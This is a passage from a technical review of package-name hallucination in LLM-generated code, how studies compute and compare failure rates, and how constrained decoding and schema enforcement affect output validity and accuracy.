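| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in the first column and the lowest in the second, because it returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Among its answers that contained code, 3.1% had an invented name, compared with 2.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

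The improvement since 2024 is mostly among open models. The open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 now does about as well as its commercial rivals, but the best rate among the five models, 3.63%, is no better than the 3.59% that Spracklen and colleagues measured for GPT-4 Turbo. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make their measured rates too low. The five do not include the strongest models of late 2026.

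Rates for Rust look much higher. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) tested six models on 2,794 programming tasks. Of the 48,494 crate names the models produced, 22.23% were not on the study's list of real crates. Rates ranged from 16.18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.90% for Claude 4 Opus.

That figure is better read as an upper limit. Standard-library modules such as `thread` made up 45.47% of the crates counted as invented. The researchers treat these as a confusion between modules and crates, but `thread::spawn` is correct Rust if an earlier line imports the module, and the detection rules they describe don't check for such an import. Other frequent entries look like parsing errors. `tu32` and `trefcell` are the ordinary Rust types `u32` and `RefCell` with a "t" in front, perhaps left over from a tab character. Excluding only the standard-library modules would lower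 the rate to about 12%.

In August 2026, Djire, Barr and colleagues reported in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* an average package hallucination rate of 29.7% for eight small open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used 1,000 tasks for each of four languages and asked the models only for a list of useful packages, not a program. Rates ranged from 7.6% for Mistral 7B in JavaScript to 63.1% for the smallest Qwen model in Rust.

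Djire and colleagues avoided counting standard-library modules as nonexistent packages. Without that correction, their average rate for Python would have been 32.3% instead of 24.7%. They conclude that earlier studies overstated Python rates by up to 9.4 percentage points, but that figure is the largest effect in their own data. Churilov followed Spracklen and colleagues' extraction method and found no standard-library modules among the flagged names, so the error does not seem to affect work using that method.

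### Rates when the request names an invented package

Models do far worse when the user has already named a package that does not exist. In September 2026, Dasu, Kundu and Tan gave 17 open-weight models 270 requests that nobody could fulfil as written (*Refusing the Impossible*). Some asked for impossible algorithms and others for made-up packages with plausible names. Answers counted as refusals if they pointed out the problem and stopped there, and as hallucinations if they warned that the package might not exist but used it anyway.

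| What the request named | Hallucinated, all 17 models | Hallucinated, five largest models |
|---|---|---|
| npm package | 94% | 87% |
| Rust crate | 87% | 84% |
| C header file | 76% | 68% |
| Go module | 63% | 50% |
| PyPI module | 63% | 50% |
| Java programming interface | 33% | 15% |

A misspelled real name misled the models only 14% of the time. The wording of the request also mattered. Across all 270 requests, the models hallucinated in 64% of answers when the user wanted an example for internal documentation and in 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language. Each request had only one wording, so differences between the tasks may explain part of this gap.

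DeepSeek V3.2 hallucinated on all 22 requests for non-existent npm packages and Rust crates. In Churilov's test, where the model chose the packages itself, it invented only 4.80% of the package names. The comparison is rough, because the tests covered different languages and DeepSeek may have switched the model behind its service during Churilov's run, but neither problem plausibly explains a gap this large.

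Djire and colleagues found a similar increase when they told the eight models they tested to install and use made-up packages. The average share of non-existent names rose from 29.7% to 73.2%. For Llama 3.1 8B in Python, it rose from 24.5% to 71.4%.

A much smaller test of the same Llama model gave a better result. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) named a made-up package in each of ten prompts, and the model used the requested name only once. It used real packages instead in six, and in the other three it switched to a similar name that the researchers also considered suspect. Ten prompts are too few to outweigh the larger studies, but the result suggests that how readily a model goes along with a request depends on how the user phrases it.

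### Why the figures differ so widely

The largest difference is between natural and induced hallucination, which should never be averaged together. Among studies of natural hallucination, rates range from under 4% to almost 30%, partly because the tasks differ. Churilov's pooled rates were 2.3% to 3.1% for questions from Stack Overflow and 4.8% to 5.4% for prompts that a language model had written from package descriptions. Djire and colleagues used only the second kind of prompt and asked only for package names, whereas a complete program may include several imports of familiar packages that lower the rate.

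Model size also matters, although the studies disagree about how much. Djire and colleagues found that the larger model in each of three families had a rate 18 to 20 percentage points below the smaller one. In the Rust study, Zheng and colleagues found no such effect. The rate was 20.41% for the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model and 20.07% for the largest, which has 64 times as many parameters. Counting errors could explain this, because if many of the flagged names came from correct code, a better model would not produce fewer of them.

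No programming language is consistently the worst for invented package names. Spracklen and colleagues found more of them in JavaScript than in Python, while all five of Churilov's models did worse in Python. A single rate for language models is therefore of little use to an engineer, who needs a figure for a model, language and kind of request similar to their own.

### Names that exist but are wrong

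Looking up a name in the registry shows only that a package with that name exists. The engineer in the earlier example needs the PDF tool "tabula-py", but a model may suggest installing "tabula", which is also on PyPI. Schipper looked it up in September 2026 and found an unrelated program that formats tables as plain text, last updated in 2012 (*Slopsquatting*, 2026). The installation succeeds, but the package cannot read PDF files. The mistake is easy to make because a program that uses tabula-py contains the line `import tabula`.

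Raj and Sahu's detector flagged 179 package names in code from two Llama models, and half of those names already existed on PyPI. They conclude that a simple existence check would catch only the other half.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the detector also collected names from import statements. Of the 90 flags for names that exist, 54 were for "pil", "faiss", "tabula", "haystack", "camelot" or "skimage". Each is the correct import name of the package the programmer probably wanted. For example, programs import the image package Pillow as PIL. The paper does not separate installation commands from imports, so many of the flagged programs may have been correct.

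An existence check can also reject correct code. Programs built with the JavaScript framework Ember import a module called `@ember/service`, which is part of Ember and has no npm package of its own. Schipper checked 34 package names that coding agents had proposed to install during August 2026. Only one was missing from the registries, and it was Schipper's own unpublished tool.

Attackers can exploit these mistakes by registering an invented name and waiting for someone to install it, a practice security researchers call slopsquatting. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes a harmless demonstration by the researcher Bar Lanyado, who noticed that models kept suggesting a package called "huggingface-cli" and published one under that name. It had 30,000 downloads in three months, although download counts can include automated copying.

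Such registrations are still rare. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names had appeared on the registries within about six months, at least one of them with malware. Once a name was registered, it would have passed a check that the package exists.

### Why models guess names

The main explanation for invented package names applies to invented facts of every kind. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that training and scoring reward plausible guesses over admitting ignorance. In its initial training, a model learns to produce text that resembles its examples. It can learn to close brackets and spell words from patterns in those examples, but it can't infer an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, the same way. Package names are similarly arbitrary, since nothing about reading PDF tables implies that the right name is "tabula-py" rather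 than "tabula".

Kalai and colleagues argue that later training does not remove this habit, because most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 points on average, while an admission of ignorance earns nothing. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *c* points. A guess that is right with probability *p* earns on average

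*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *c* / (1 + *c*). With a penalty of one point, guessing pays only when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues recommend penalties of this kind, with the rule stated in the instructions.

Some of the evidence on packages fits this account. Dasu and colleagues point out that developers test coding models almost entirely on tasks that have a solution, where a refusal earns no credit. In their experiment, 19% of the hallucinated answers included a warning that something might not exist or might be impossible but still supplied the code, so lack of knowledge cannot fully explain those answers.

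But many bad guesses already fail a programming test, because a program that imports a missing package does not run. If the model knows a suitable real package or could write the function itself, inventing a name is the worse choice even without an extra penalty for wrong answers. The scoring argument is therefore most convincing when the model knows no alternative or the user has insisted on a particular package.

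Scoring also does not explain why larger models improve more on some requests than on others. In Dasu and colleagues' test, hallucination fell from 84% in the smallest models to 32% in the largest on requests that were impossible in theory, but only from 88% to 61% on plausible names that do not exist. A general reward for answering should affect both kinds of request. The argument about arbitrary facts fits the difference better, because many texts explain why a famous problem has no solution, but hardly any state that a particular package was never published.

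Models may also have learned some of the wrong names from their training data instead of guessing them. All five models Churilov tested produced the same 104 nonexistent names. These made up 5% of the distinct nonexistent names but 42% of the times one appeared. Churilov suggests that tutorials and forum posts often call a package by its module name or an informal name, and that developers train their models on much of the same text.

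Models also repeat invented names when researchers rerun a prompt. According to IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced invented names, and 43% of the names appeared in all ten reruns. This could mean that the model learned the wrong name, or that the name is a guess that happens to be its most probable answer. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), which used prompts from real conversations, found that newer models invented fewer names and that their mistakes were mostly one-offs.

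None of these package studies directly tested whether scoring encourages guessing by training a model under different scoring rules. The explanation is plausible, but the studies do not show how many invented package names scoring causes.

### Asking the model to confirm each name

One possible remedy is to ask the model whether each package exists before it gives its final answer. Zheng and colleagues tried this with three open models in the Rust study, prompting each model to check the exact name of every crate. If the model judged that a crate did not exist, it had to write a new answer without that crate, up to three times.

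| Model | Ordinary prompt | With self-check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 21.92% | 18.66% |
| OpenCoder | 19.28% | 17.06% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.07% | 17.76% |

The rate fell by two to three percentage points, but the self-check may not have caused the whole drop. The same prompt also included an instruction to write standard-library modules with their full path, such as `std::thread`, which alone would stop the researchers' program from mistaking them for crates.

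Djire and colleagues tested a similar review, in which the model criticised and revised its own list of packages up to five times. They compared it with six other defences, including retrieval, which searches the registry for packages relevant to the task and adds the results to the prompt. The table gives averages over all eight models and four languages.

| Defence | Invented names when the model chooses | Invented names when the request contains one |
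|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | 73.2% |
| Always taking the most probable token | 25.6% | 74.7% |
| Reviewing its own answer | 25.6% | 59.9% |
| Retrieval from the registry | 18.1% | 59.3% |

With ordinary requests, self-review did no better on average than setting the temperature to zero, which requires no extra work. Self-review helped more when the request contained a made-up name, but most of the packages in the answers still did not exist. The remaining four defences change how the model selects tokens, for instance by comparing its early and late layers. With ordinary requests, they averaged between 26.5% and 38.0%, and only one did better than no defence.

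The effect of self-review varied widely between models. It nearly halved the rate of invented packages for Llama 3.1 8B, from 30.6% to 16.4%, but raised it for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B from 23.0% to 27.6%. The benefit also did not reliably extend to complete programs, where self-review increased the number of both real and invented packages.

Retrieval had the lowest average rate, but it raised the rate in one language, JavaScript, from 23% to 36%. It cut the rate from 35% to 12% in Ruby and from 38% to 13% in Rust. Djire and colleagues suspect a problem with their npm search. In the Rust study, retrieval lowered the rate by one to two percentage points for two models and slightly raised it for the third, so the quality of the search probably matters a great deal.

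A low rate of nonexistent packages can also mean that a model has stopped recommending anything useful. To check for this, Djire and colleagues measured how many of the suggested packages were relevant to the task. Always taking the most probable token scored best, ahead of self-review. They did not report a relevance score for retrieval.

Self-checks are weak because the model relies on the same memory that produced the name. If it has learned that "tabula" reads PDF files, it is likely to confirm the mistake. A larger model from the same family may not help much either. Raj and Sahu took 85 prompts on which Llama 3.1 8B had failed and gave them to Llama 3.3 70B, which failed on 71. They recommend a second model from another developer but did not test one. The 104 names that all of Churilov's models invented show that even models from different developers can share an error.

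These tests of self-checking used small or older open models, so they don't show how well the strongest current models would do. A program that checks names against the registry avoids the problem of shared memory. It can run after the model has finished or, as in *PackMonitor* (2026), while the model is still writing. It would still accept "tabula", so someone also has to compare the package's description with the task.

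## How failure rates are calculated and compared

Two researchers can report very different failure rates from the same outputs if they divide by different totals or treat retries and missing results differently.

### Four denominators

Suppose an engineer asks a model ten times for ten altered versions of the door controller, or 100 in all. The model returns 80 versions, a parser can read 72 of them, and 54 compile. Only one of the ten responses contains ten versions that all compile.

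| Denominator | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Versions requested | 54 / 100 | 54% |
| Versions returned | 54 / 80 | 67.5% |
| Versions parsed | 54 / 72 | 75% |
| Whole responses | 1 / 10 | 10% |

The 54% figure is the relevant one for an engineer who needs 100 working versions. The 75% figure is more useful to someone trying to reduce compile errors, because it leaves out items lost earlier. The 10% figure matters if a script loads each response as a batch and stops at the first bad version.

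The 54% is the usable yield, and it is also the product of the success rates at each step:

usable yield = (returned / requested) × (parsed / returned) × (compiled / parsed)

= 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.54

Each rate is conditional, calculated only over the items that passed the previous step. If a study instead reports its compile rate as a share of all returned items, multiplying it by the parse rate counts the parse failures twice.

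The Stateflow results have this problem. For GPT-4o on the door chart, Valle and colleagues report a count ratio of 1.000, a generability of 0.944 and a compilability of 0.730, from 1,200 requested mutants. Their definition of compilability is unclear, so the number of usable mutants depends on which of two meanings applies.

| Compilability is a share of | Calculation | Usable yield | Mutants |
|---|---|---|---|
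| All mutants the model proposed | 1.000 × 0.730 | 73.0% | 876 |
| Mutants the parser could rebuild | 1.000 × 0.944 × 0.730 | 68.9% | 827 |

A compilability higher than the generability would rule out the first meaning, since a mutant cannot compile unless the parser has rebuilt it, but the paper's tables contain no such result. The choice of meaning makes more difference for weaker models. Hermes 3, for example, has a yield of 54% on the door under the first meaning and 45% under the second. The choice also affects comparisons between models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o tie at 73% under the first meaning, but under the second GPT-3.5 has 66% and GPT-4o has 69%.

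The yield would be lower still if the engineer also rejected duplicates, which made up 40.6% of GPT-4o's door mutants. That rate can't be multiplied with the others, because the paper does not report how many of the duplicates compiled.

### Refused calls counted as rejected schemas

Some failures come from the service that runs the model rather than from the model's output. Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026), in *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on converting web pages to JSON. They used the provider's structured-output mode, which first compiles the schema into a grammar. When the service refused a request, their program retried it in plain JSON mode. This happened in 1,704 of 2,760 completed calls, and an earlier report of the run gave a schema rejection rate of 62%.

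A rate limit caused most of the refusals. The provider allowed 20 grammar compilations per minute, and the program, which made up to 16 calls at once, hit this limit 1,459 times. Only 245 refusals were rejections of the schema itself, mostly because it was too large to compile or used an unsupported feature.

Those 245 are at least 8.9% of all calls, the minimum because the service might also have rejected some of the schemas it did not check. Of the 1,301 calls in which it did check the schema, it rejected 18.8%. This rate is probably too high for the full set, because complex schemas are overrepresented among the 1,301. The rate limit stopped more than half of the calls with the simplest schemas and none of the 32 with the most complex ones. Applying the rejection rate in each of the study's six complexity groups to all the calls in that group gives an overall rate of about 15%.

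The same run also produces four different rates of compliance with the schema.

| How the calculation treats refused calls | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 99.9% |
| Scores the output from the plain JSON mode | 98.3% |
| Counts genuine rejections as failures and scores the plain JSON output for the rest | 89.9% |
| Counts every refusal as a failure | 38.2% |

An engineer whose program has the same fallback can expect about 98.3%. Brach and colleagues treat 89.9% as an upper bound for a program without a fallback, because it is correct only if none of the schemas stopped by the rate limit would have been rejected. The 38.2% mainly reflects how fast the program sent its requests.

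### Averages over items and over prompts

Suppose a model answers three requests for package names. Two answers each name two real packages. The third names 16 packages, 8 of which do not exist. An average over items gives 8 / 20, or 40% invented names. An average over prompts takes the mean of the three answers' rates, (0% + 0% + 50%) / 3, or about 17%. The long answer dominates the first figure because it supplies 16 of the 20 names.

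Djire and colleagues published both the average over items and the average over prompts for their eight small models. For Rust, 63.1% of the package names from Qwen2.5 1.5B were invented, but the average over prompts was 39.8%. The average over items is higher in most of their results, which suggests that the models invented a larger share of names when they wrote longer lists.

Empty answers can also widen the gap. The researchers score an empty answer as 0% invented, so a model can lower its average over prompts by giving no answer. For Ruby, 40.8% of the package names DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B gave were invented, but its average over prompts was 17.6%. It named fewer than one package per prompt on average, so some of its answers must have been empty. If half had been empty, the average over the other half would have been about 35%.

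The average over items suits someone who will install every suggested package. The average over prompts is better for judging how a typical request will turn out, if the study also reports how many answers were empty.

Frequent requests can dominate an average in the same way as long answers. Brach and colleagues started with about nine million logged requests from users of a web-scraping library in 2025. Two schemas for Chinese shopping sites accounted for nearly five million of them. In the full log, 93% of outputs complied with their schemas. When the researchers kept at most five examples per schema, the figure rose to 96.5%, although no output had changed. Even then, at least half of the examples came from one template for book contents, which counted as a new schema for each book because it included the book's title. Compliance fell to about 20% for schemas with seven or more levels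 of nesting, a drop that neither average shows.

### First attempts, all attempts and final results

When a model can retry, its success rate depends on whether the calculation uses first attempts, final results or all attempts. Suppose a model writes programs for ten machine parts and tries again whenever a program fails. Nine programs run on the first attempt, and the other runs on its eleventh. The success rate is 90% for first attempts, 100% for final results and 50% for all attempts (10 successes in 20).

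Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CADForge*, count every execution in a test of systems that turn a single picture into a CAD program. They argue that final success hides how many failures a system needed to get there. Their validity rate is

successful executions / all executions

GPT-5.5 scored 83.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.0%. Comparing their final success rates would not have distinguished the models, because the researchers kept querying each one until its code ran.

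The measure is less useful for comparing systems that divide up the work differently. GPT-5.5 on its own writes a program for the whole object, and each program counts as one attempt. Lu and colleagues' own system, CADForge, uses GPT-5.5 to build the object one component at a time, and each attempt at a component counts separately. CADForge's success rate was 93.8%, ten points higher than that of GPT-5.5 alone. If an object had five components and each execution had an independent 93.8% chance of success, CADForge would build the whole object without a failed execution only 73% of the time (0.938⁵). Its higher rate therefore doesn't show that it is less likely to hit an error while building an object. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to define "attempt" in a way that suits every system.

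Comparisons within one system are safer. CADForge's rate was 91.1% without its ready-made functions for error-prone operations and 93.8% with them, and an attempt was defined the same way in both cases.

Counting every execution also gives more weight to difficult objects, because each failure adds another attempt to the total, as the example with ten parts shows. A study avoids most of these problems by reporting the first-attempt rate, the final rate and the average number of attempts.

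### Missing results

A program that produces no shape cannot be scored for quality, and many studies leave such cases out. This inflates the scores of models that often fail, because the remaining outputs probably come from easier tasks.

*EXPCONCAD* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on 200 difficult descriptions of shapes, and GPT-5 scored pictures of the output from 0 to 10. All the results below use the model Qwen3.5-27B.

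| Method | No valid shape | Score, valid shapes only | Score, all 200 descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 50.5% | 4.68 | 3.33 |
| Request to reason step by step | 67.0% | 5.18 | 3.05 |
| The researchers' system | 2.0% | 6.34 | 6.26 |

Asking the model to reason looks better than a plain request if only valid shapes count, but worse if every description counts. The average of 5.18 covers only 66 shapes.

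For the last column, the researchers gave each missing result a score near the worst of the valid ones, using the 10th percentile where higher is better and the 90th percentile for measures of error. The published averages imply that each missing shape in the first two rows received about 2 points. The plain request would still score higher with any assigned score below about 3.7.

Giving missing results poor scores also helps Liu and colleagues' own system, which rarely fails. With GPT-5 as the model, the rival system CADCodeVerify had slightly better average overlap with the intended shapes when only valid outputs counted (0.378 against 0.373), but worse overlap (0.326 against 0.371) once the 21% of its results that were missing received poor scores. The adjustment is still reasonable, since an engineer cannot use a part that does not exist, and the researchers publish the scores both with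 and without it. If anything, 2 points out of 10 is generous for a missing shape. Singh and colleagues' structured-output benchmark gives such failures zero.

### How much could be chance

Even a carefully defined rate would change somewhat if the researchers ran the test again. If a share *p* of *n* independent trials succeeds, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Taking *n* as 1,200 gives a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points for GPT-4o's 73.0% compilability on the door. But the mutants are not independent, because the model wrote them in batches of 25, and mutants in the same batch share a prompt and may share a mistake.

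*GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, gives a standard correction from survey research, the design effect:

1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of items in a group and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated items to 1 for items that always succeed or fail together. With 25 mutants per batch and an assumed *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the 1,200 mutants provide only as much information as 353 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to 4.6 points. In simulations reported in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), accounting for groups made standard errors 1.4 to 2.1 times as large on average, depending on how alike the answers within a group were.

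Repeated attempts at one prompt also form a group, so the software library described in *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups of answers instead of single answers when it estimates the margin of error.

Failure rates measured on only a few source artefacts are imprecise, even when each artefact yields many outputs. GPT-4o's compilability on the four Stateflow charts was 73.0%, 89.5%, 82.7% and 84.0%, an average of 82.3%. Treating all 4,800 requested mutants as independent gives a margin of about one point, but this ignores the variation between charts, which matters more to an engineer with a fifth chart. A standard calculation from the four averages gives a margin of about 11 points for the average over similar charts, and a single new chart could fall further away. Generating more mutants from the same four charts would barely narrow the 11-point margin.

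Even those 11 points are a rough estimate, because they come from only four charts, which the researchers did not choose at random. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that common methods for grouped data understate the error when there are few groups, and that benchmarks often draw on only two to ten sources. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty along with a language model's accuracy. Across 22 language models, this approach measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods, but the approach still needs enough varied tasks.

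A perfect score also leaves the true failure rate uncertain. If that rate is *p*, the chance of 100 independent successes in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* is 2.95%, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate after 100 trials with no failures is about 3%. For *n* trials with no failures, the limit is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. If the 100 trials were five attempts at each of 20 prompts, and all attempts at a prompt had the same outcome, the limit would rise to about 14%.

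GPT-4o's perfect count ratio in the Stateflow study covers 4,800 mutants, but the total cost of €3.99 and the cost per prompt of €0.0208 imply that they came from only 192 prompts. Even if every response contained exactly 25 mutants and the responses were independent, up to 1.5% of similar requests could return the wrong number of mutants.

### Comparing two published rates

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance, describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as only beginning to emerge. Readers often have to work out whether two rates measure the same thing. For example, GPT-4o has a compile rate of 73.0% for the Stateflow door and 84.4% for the Structured Text controller programs described earlier.

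| | Stateflow door | Structured Text |
|---|---|---|
| What the model writes | Changes to an existing chart | A new program |
| Denominator | Proposed or rebuilt mutants (unclear) | All 301 tasks |
| Items per response | 25 | 1 |
| Source artefacts | 1 chart | 301 tasks |
| Corrections after an error | None | None |
| Date of the test | Not stated | September 2026 |

The 11-point difference doesn't show that GPT-4o is better at Structured Text than at Stateflow, because almost everything else differs too. A fair comparison would change one thing at a time. To compare two models, researchers should give both the same tasks and look at the difference on each task, so that hard tasks affect both equally. Detecting a small difference still takes many questions. In an example from *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, about 969 questions give an 80%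 chance of detecting a true difference of three percentage points. Comparing many models also produces more false positives. Eight models make 28 pairs, so if all eight were equally good, testing each pair with a 5% false-positive rate would still find 1.4 differences on average. *evalci* includes corrections for multiple comparisons.

A reader needs the exact model version and the test date, because a provider can change the model it offers under the same name. Valle and colleagues give each model's release month, but not its exact version or the test date. A reader also needs the full prompt, since rewording one sentence cut Claude Opus 4.8's compliance with exact word counts by 45 points. The study should state how many retries it allowed, whether the model saw the error message, and which attempts the rate includes. It should also describe what the parser did before rejecting an output,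 because a parser that stops at a code fence can leave other errors undetected.

The most useful addition would be the number of items requested for each prompt, the number returned, the number that passed each check, and the number of calls that failed because of the service. Readers could then calculate both studies' rates in the same way.

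## Preventing, detecting and repairing failures

Software can block some failures while a language model is still writing. Others appear only when a tool reads the finished text, and the engineer then has to send it back for correction or request a replacement.

### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a given grammar or schema. It works in four steps.

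1. Before generation starts, software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may follow what. In the conversion that *Grammar-Constrained (CFL) Reachability* (2026) describes, an object with fixed fields becomes a chain of rules, an array becomes a rule that can repeat itself, and a choice between types becomes a set of alternatives.
2. At each point in the text, the software works out which tokens the grammar permits next.
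3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to one again.
4. The model picks one of the permitted tokens, and the software returns to step 2.

In the first section's example, a model had to name the state that follows closing. It gave "Closed" a probability of 90%, "Blocked" 7% and the nonexistent state "Ajar" 3%. If the software rules out "Ajar", dividing the other two probabilities by their total of 97% raises "Closed" to 92.8% and "Blocked" to 7.2%.

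The schema below applies this to the door controller. It specifies five altered transitions and allows only the five existing state names.

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "versions": {
      "type": "array",
      "minItems": 5,
      "maxItems": 5,
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "from": {"enum": ["Closed", "Opening", "Open", "Closing", "Blocked"]},
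          "to": {"enum": ["Closed", "Opening", "Open", "Closing", "Blocked"]},
          "when": {"type": "string"}
        },
        "required": ["from", "to", "when"],
        "additionalProperties": false
      }
    }
  },
  "required": ["versions"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The keyword "enum" lists the permitted values. After four entries, the software blocks the bracket that would close the list, and after five it blocks the comma that would start a sixth. A finished response therefore can't have the wrong number of entries, a missing field or an invented state, but an output limit can still cut a response off before it is finished.

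A short program can read the list of states from each controller and insert it into the schema, so engineers don't have to write the list by hand.

### What a schema cannot guarantee

Many services would not enforce this schema in full. Every provider supports a different subset of JSON Schema, according to dottxt, a company that makes software for structured output. An example in dottxt's documentation limits a list to between one and four entries, but Amazon Bedrock accepts only 0 or 1 as a list's minimum length, so it cannot enforce a list of five. Bedrock supports "enum" but not limits on numbers or on the length of text. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* lists the same two exclusions for the Claude models it hosts.

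Unsupported schema rules can become requests without the engineer noticing. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a helper function that moves such rules out of the schema and into the field descriptions. The model then receives "at least five entries" as an instruction, which it may or may not follow. Schema rules also go unenforced in OpenAI's older JSON mode, which ensures only that the output is valid JSON. A newer mode also enforces the schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tests six constrained-decoding frameworks and distinguishes the schemas a framework claims to support (declared coverage) from those it handles in practice (empirical coverage).

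An engineer can work around the missing list length by replacing the list with an object that has five required fields, "version_1" to "version_5". According to OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, the model will not omit a required field. Isaku and colleagues similarly gave each of their three medical tests its own field.

Rules that link fields are harder to enforce. The schema above accepts a transition from "Blocked" to "Closed", although a blocked door should open before it closes. An engineer could list each permitted pair of states as a separate alternative, which is manageable for this door but not for a chart with hundreds of transitions. A schema cannot express the rules that all five versions must behave differently and that every condition must compile, so code must check both afterwards.

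Constrained decoding can also force the model into a name that exists but is wrong. Suppose the model has to name the door's next state once an obstacle has gone, and the right answer is "Opening". The model gives the single token "Opening" a probability of 40% and the token "Block" 60%. After "Block", it gives 99% to "Cleared", which would form the undeclared name "BlockCleared", and 1% to "ed". The software allows "Block" because "Blocked" is a declared state, but it then has to reject "Cleared", so the model ends up with "Blocked".

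| Name | Ordinary generation | Constrained decoding | Discarding undeclared names and trying again |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlockCleared | 59.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Blocked | 0.6% | 60% | 1.5% |
| Opening | 40% | 40% | 98.5% |

In this invented case, the constraint turns a name that means "the obstacle has gone" into one that means the opposite, and no reference check will detect the change. Discarding bad names and trying again gives a much better result but takes about 2.5 attempts on average. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes methods that approximate the probabilities in the last column with less waste, since computing those probabilities exactly is impractical.

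In 2024 Willison quoted OpenAI's Ted Sanders on why the company had not made strict schemas the default. The first request with each new schema is slow because the service has to convert the schema into a grammar. Failures are also rarer but worse, since a model that goes wrong can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output.

### Whether format restrictions harm reasoning

Some researchers have found that models give worse answers when they must answer in JSON. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is asking for JSON or blocking tokens that would break the format.

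Lee and colleagues gave models the same prompt with and without constrained decoding, to separate the effect of the decoding from that of the prompt. They tested the models on competition mathematics, graduate science and logic puzzles, and compared each result with a free-form answer. The table shows the JSON results averaged across the three tests, with the models' extended reasoning switched off.

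| Model | Change when the prompt asks for JSON | Change with constrained decoding as well |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −8.3 points | −12.1 points |
| Qwen3-32B | −6.8 | −9.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −2.0 | −2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +4.7 | +1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.5 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +1.9 | +4.3 |

For the three open-weight models in the table, most of the loss came from the request itself. The three commercial models lost nothing on average. But GPT-5.4 nano got much worse under constrained decoding in other formats, dropping 59 points in mathematics with XML, for example, so the JSON result doesn't hold for every format.

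Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and argue that blocking tokens cannot make a model's answer worse if the prompt stays the same and the right answer fits the constraint. The proof is short. Let *P* be the probability that the model writes the correct answer, token by token, after a given piece of reasoning. At each step *t* the permitted tokens have a total probability *Z*ₜ, which is at most 1, and the software divides by it. The probability of the correct answer becomes

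*P* / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₙ)

which is never less than *P*. In the door example, "Opening" kept its 40% because the software blocked nothing on the way to it. Even there, the constraint did no harm to the rate of correct answers. It only replaced an error that a program can detect with one that it can't, which for an engineer may be the worse outcome.

The proof also holds the reasoning fixed. If the model has to reason inside a JSON field, the constraint affects the reasoning too, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that it could then raise or lower accuracy. In their experiments, six Qwen models had to join the last letters of four names. When the models reasoned freely and a second step put the answer into JSON, constrained decoding raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Five of the six did worse when they reasoned inside the JSON. Qwen3.5-9B scored 77.0% that way and 91.6% with free reasoning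 first.

Constrained decoding can reduce a very small model's accuracy. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry matched the schema, with or without constrained decoding, but 91.5% were correct when JSON was requested only in the prompt and 48.0% were correct with constrained decoding. Nearly all the errors under constrained decoding were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting, which a calendar program would have accepted.

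Nguyen and colleagues argue that blocking tokens cannot explain this drop if the software permitted the exact text that the model would otherwise have written. A more likely cause is a difference between the two set-ups, such as in the wording of the prompt, the order of the fields or the spacing. An engineer who switches on constrained decoding should therefore compare the values before and after, because the rate of valid output will not reveal such a problem.

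Whichever cause dominates, the practical remedy is to have the model reason first and format the result afterwards. Lee and colleagues found that this recovered most of the lost accuracy, whether the model formatted its answer in a second request or used extended reasoning before answering in a single request. None of these tests involved engineering artefacts, and most used simple schemas. For current commercial models, the evidence gives little reason to avoid JSON.

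### Package names

*PackMonitor* applies constrained decoding to the names of Python packages. It starts when the model writes `pip install`, the command that downloads a package. It then permits only tokens that could still lead to a name on its list of package names, and a space or line break only after a complete name.

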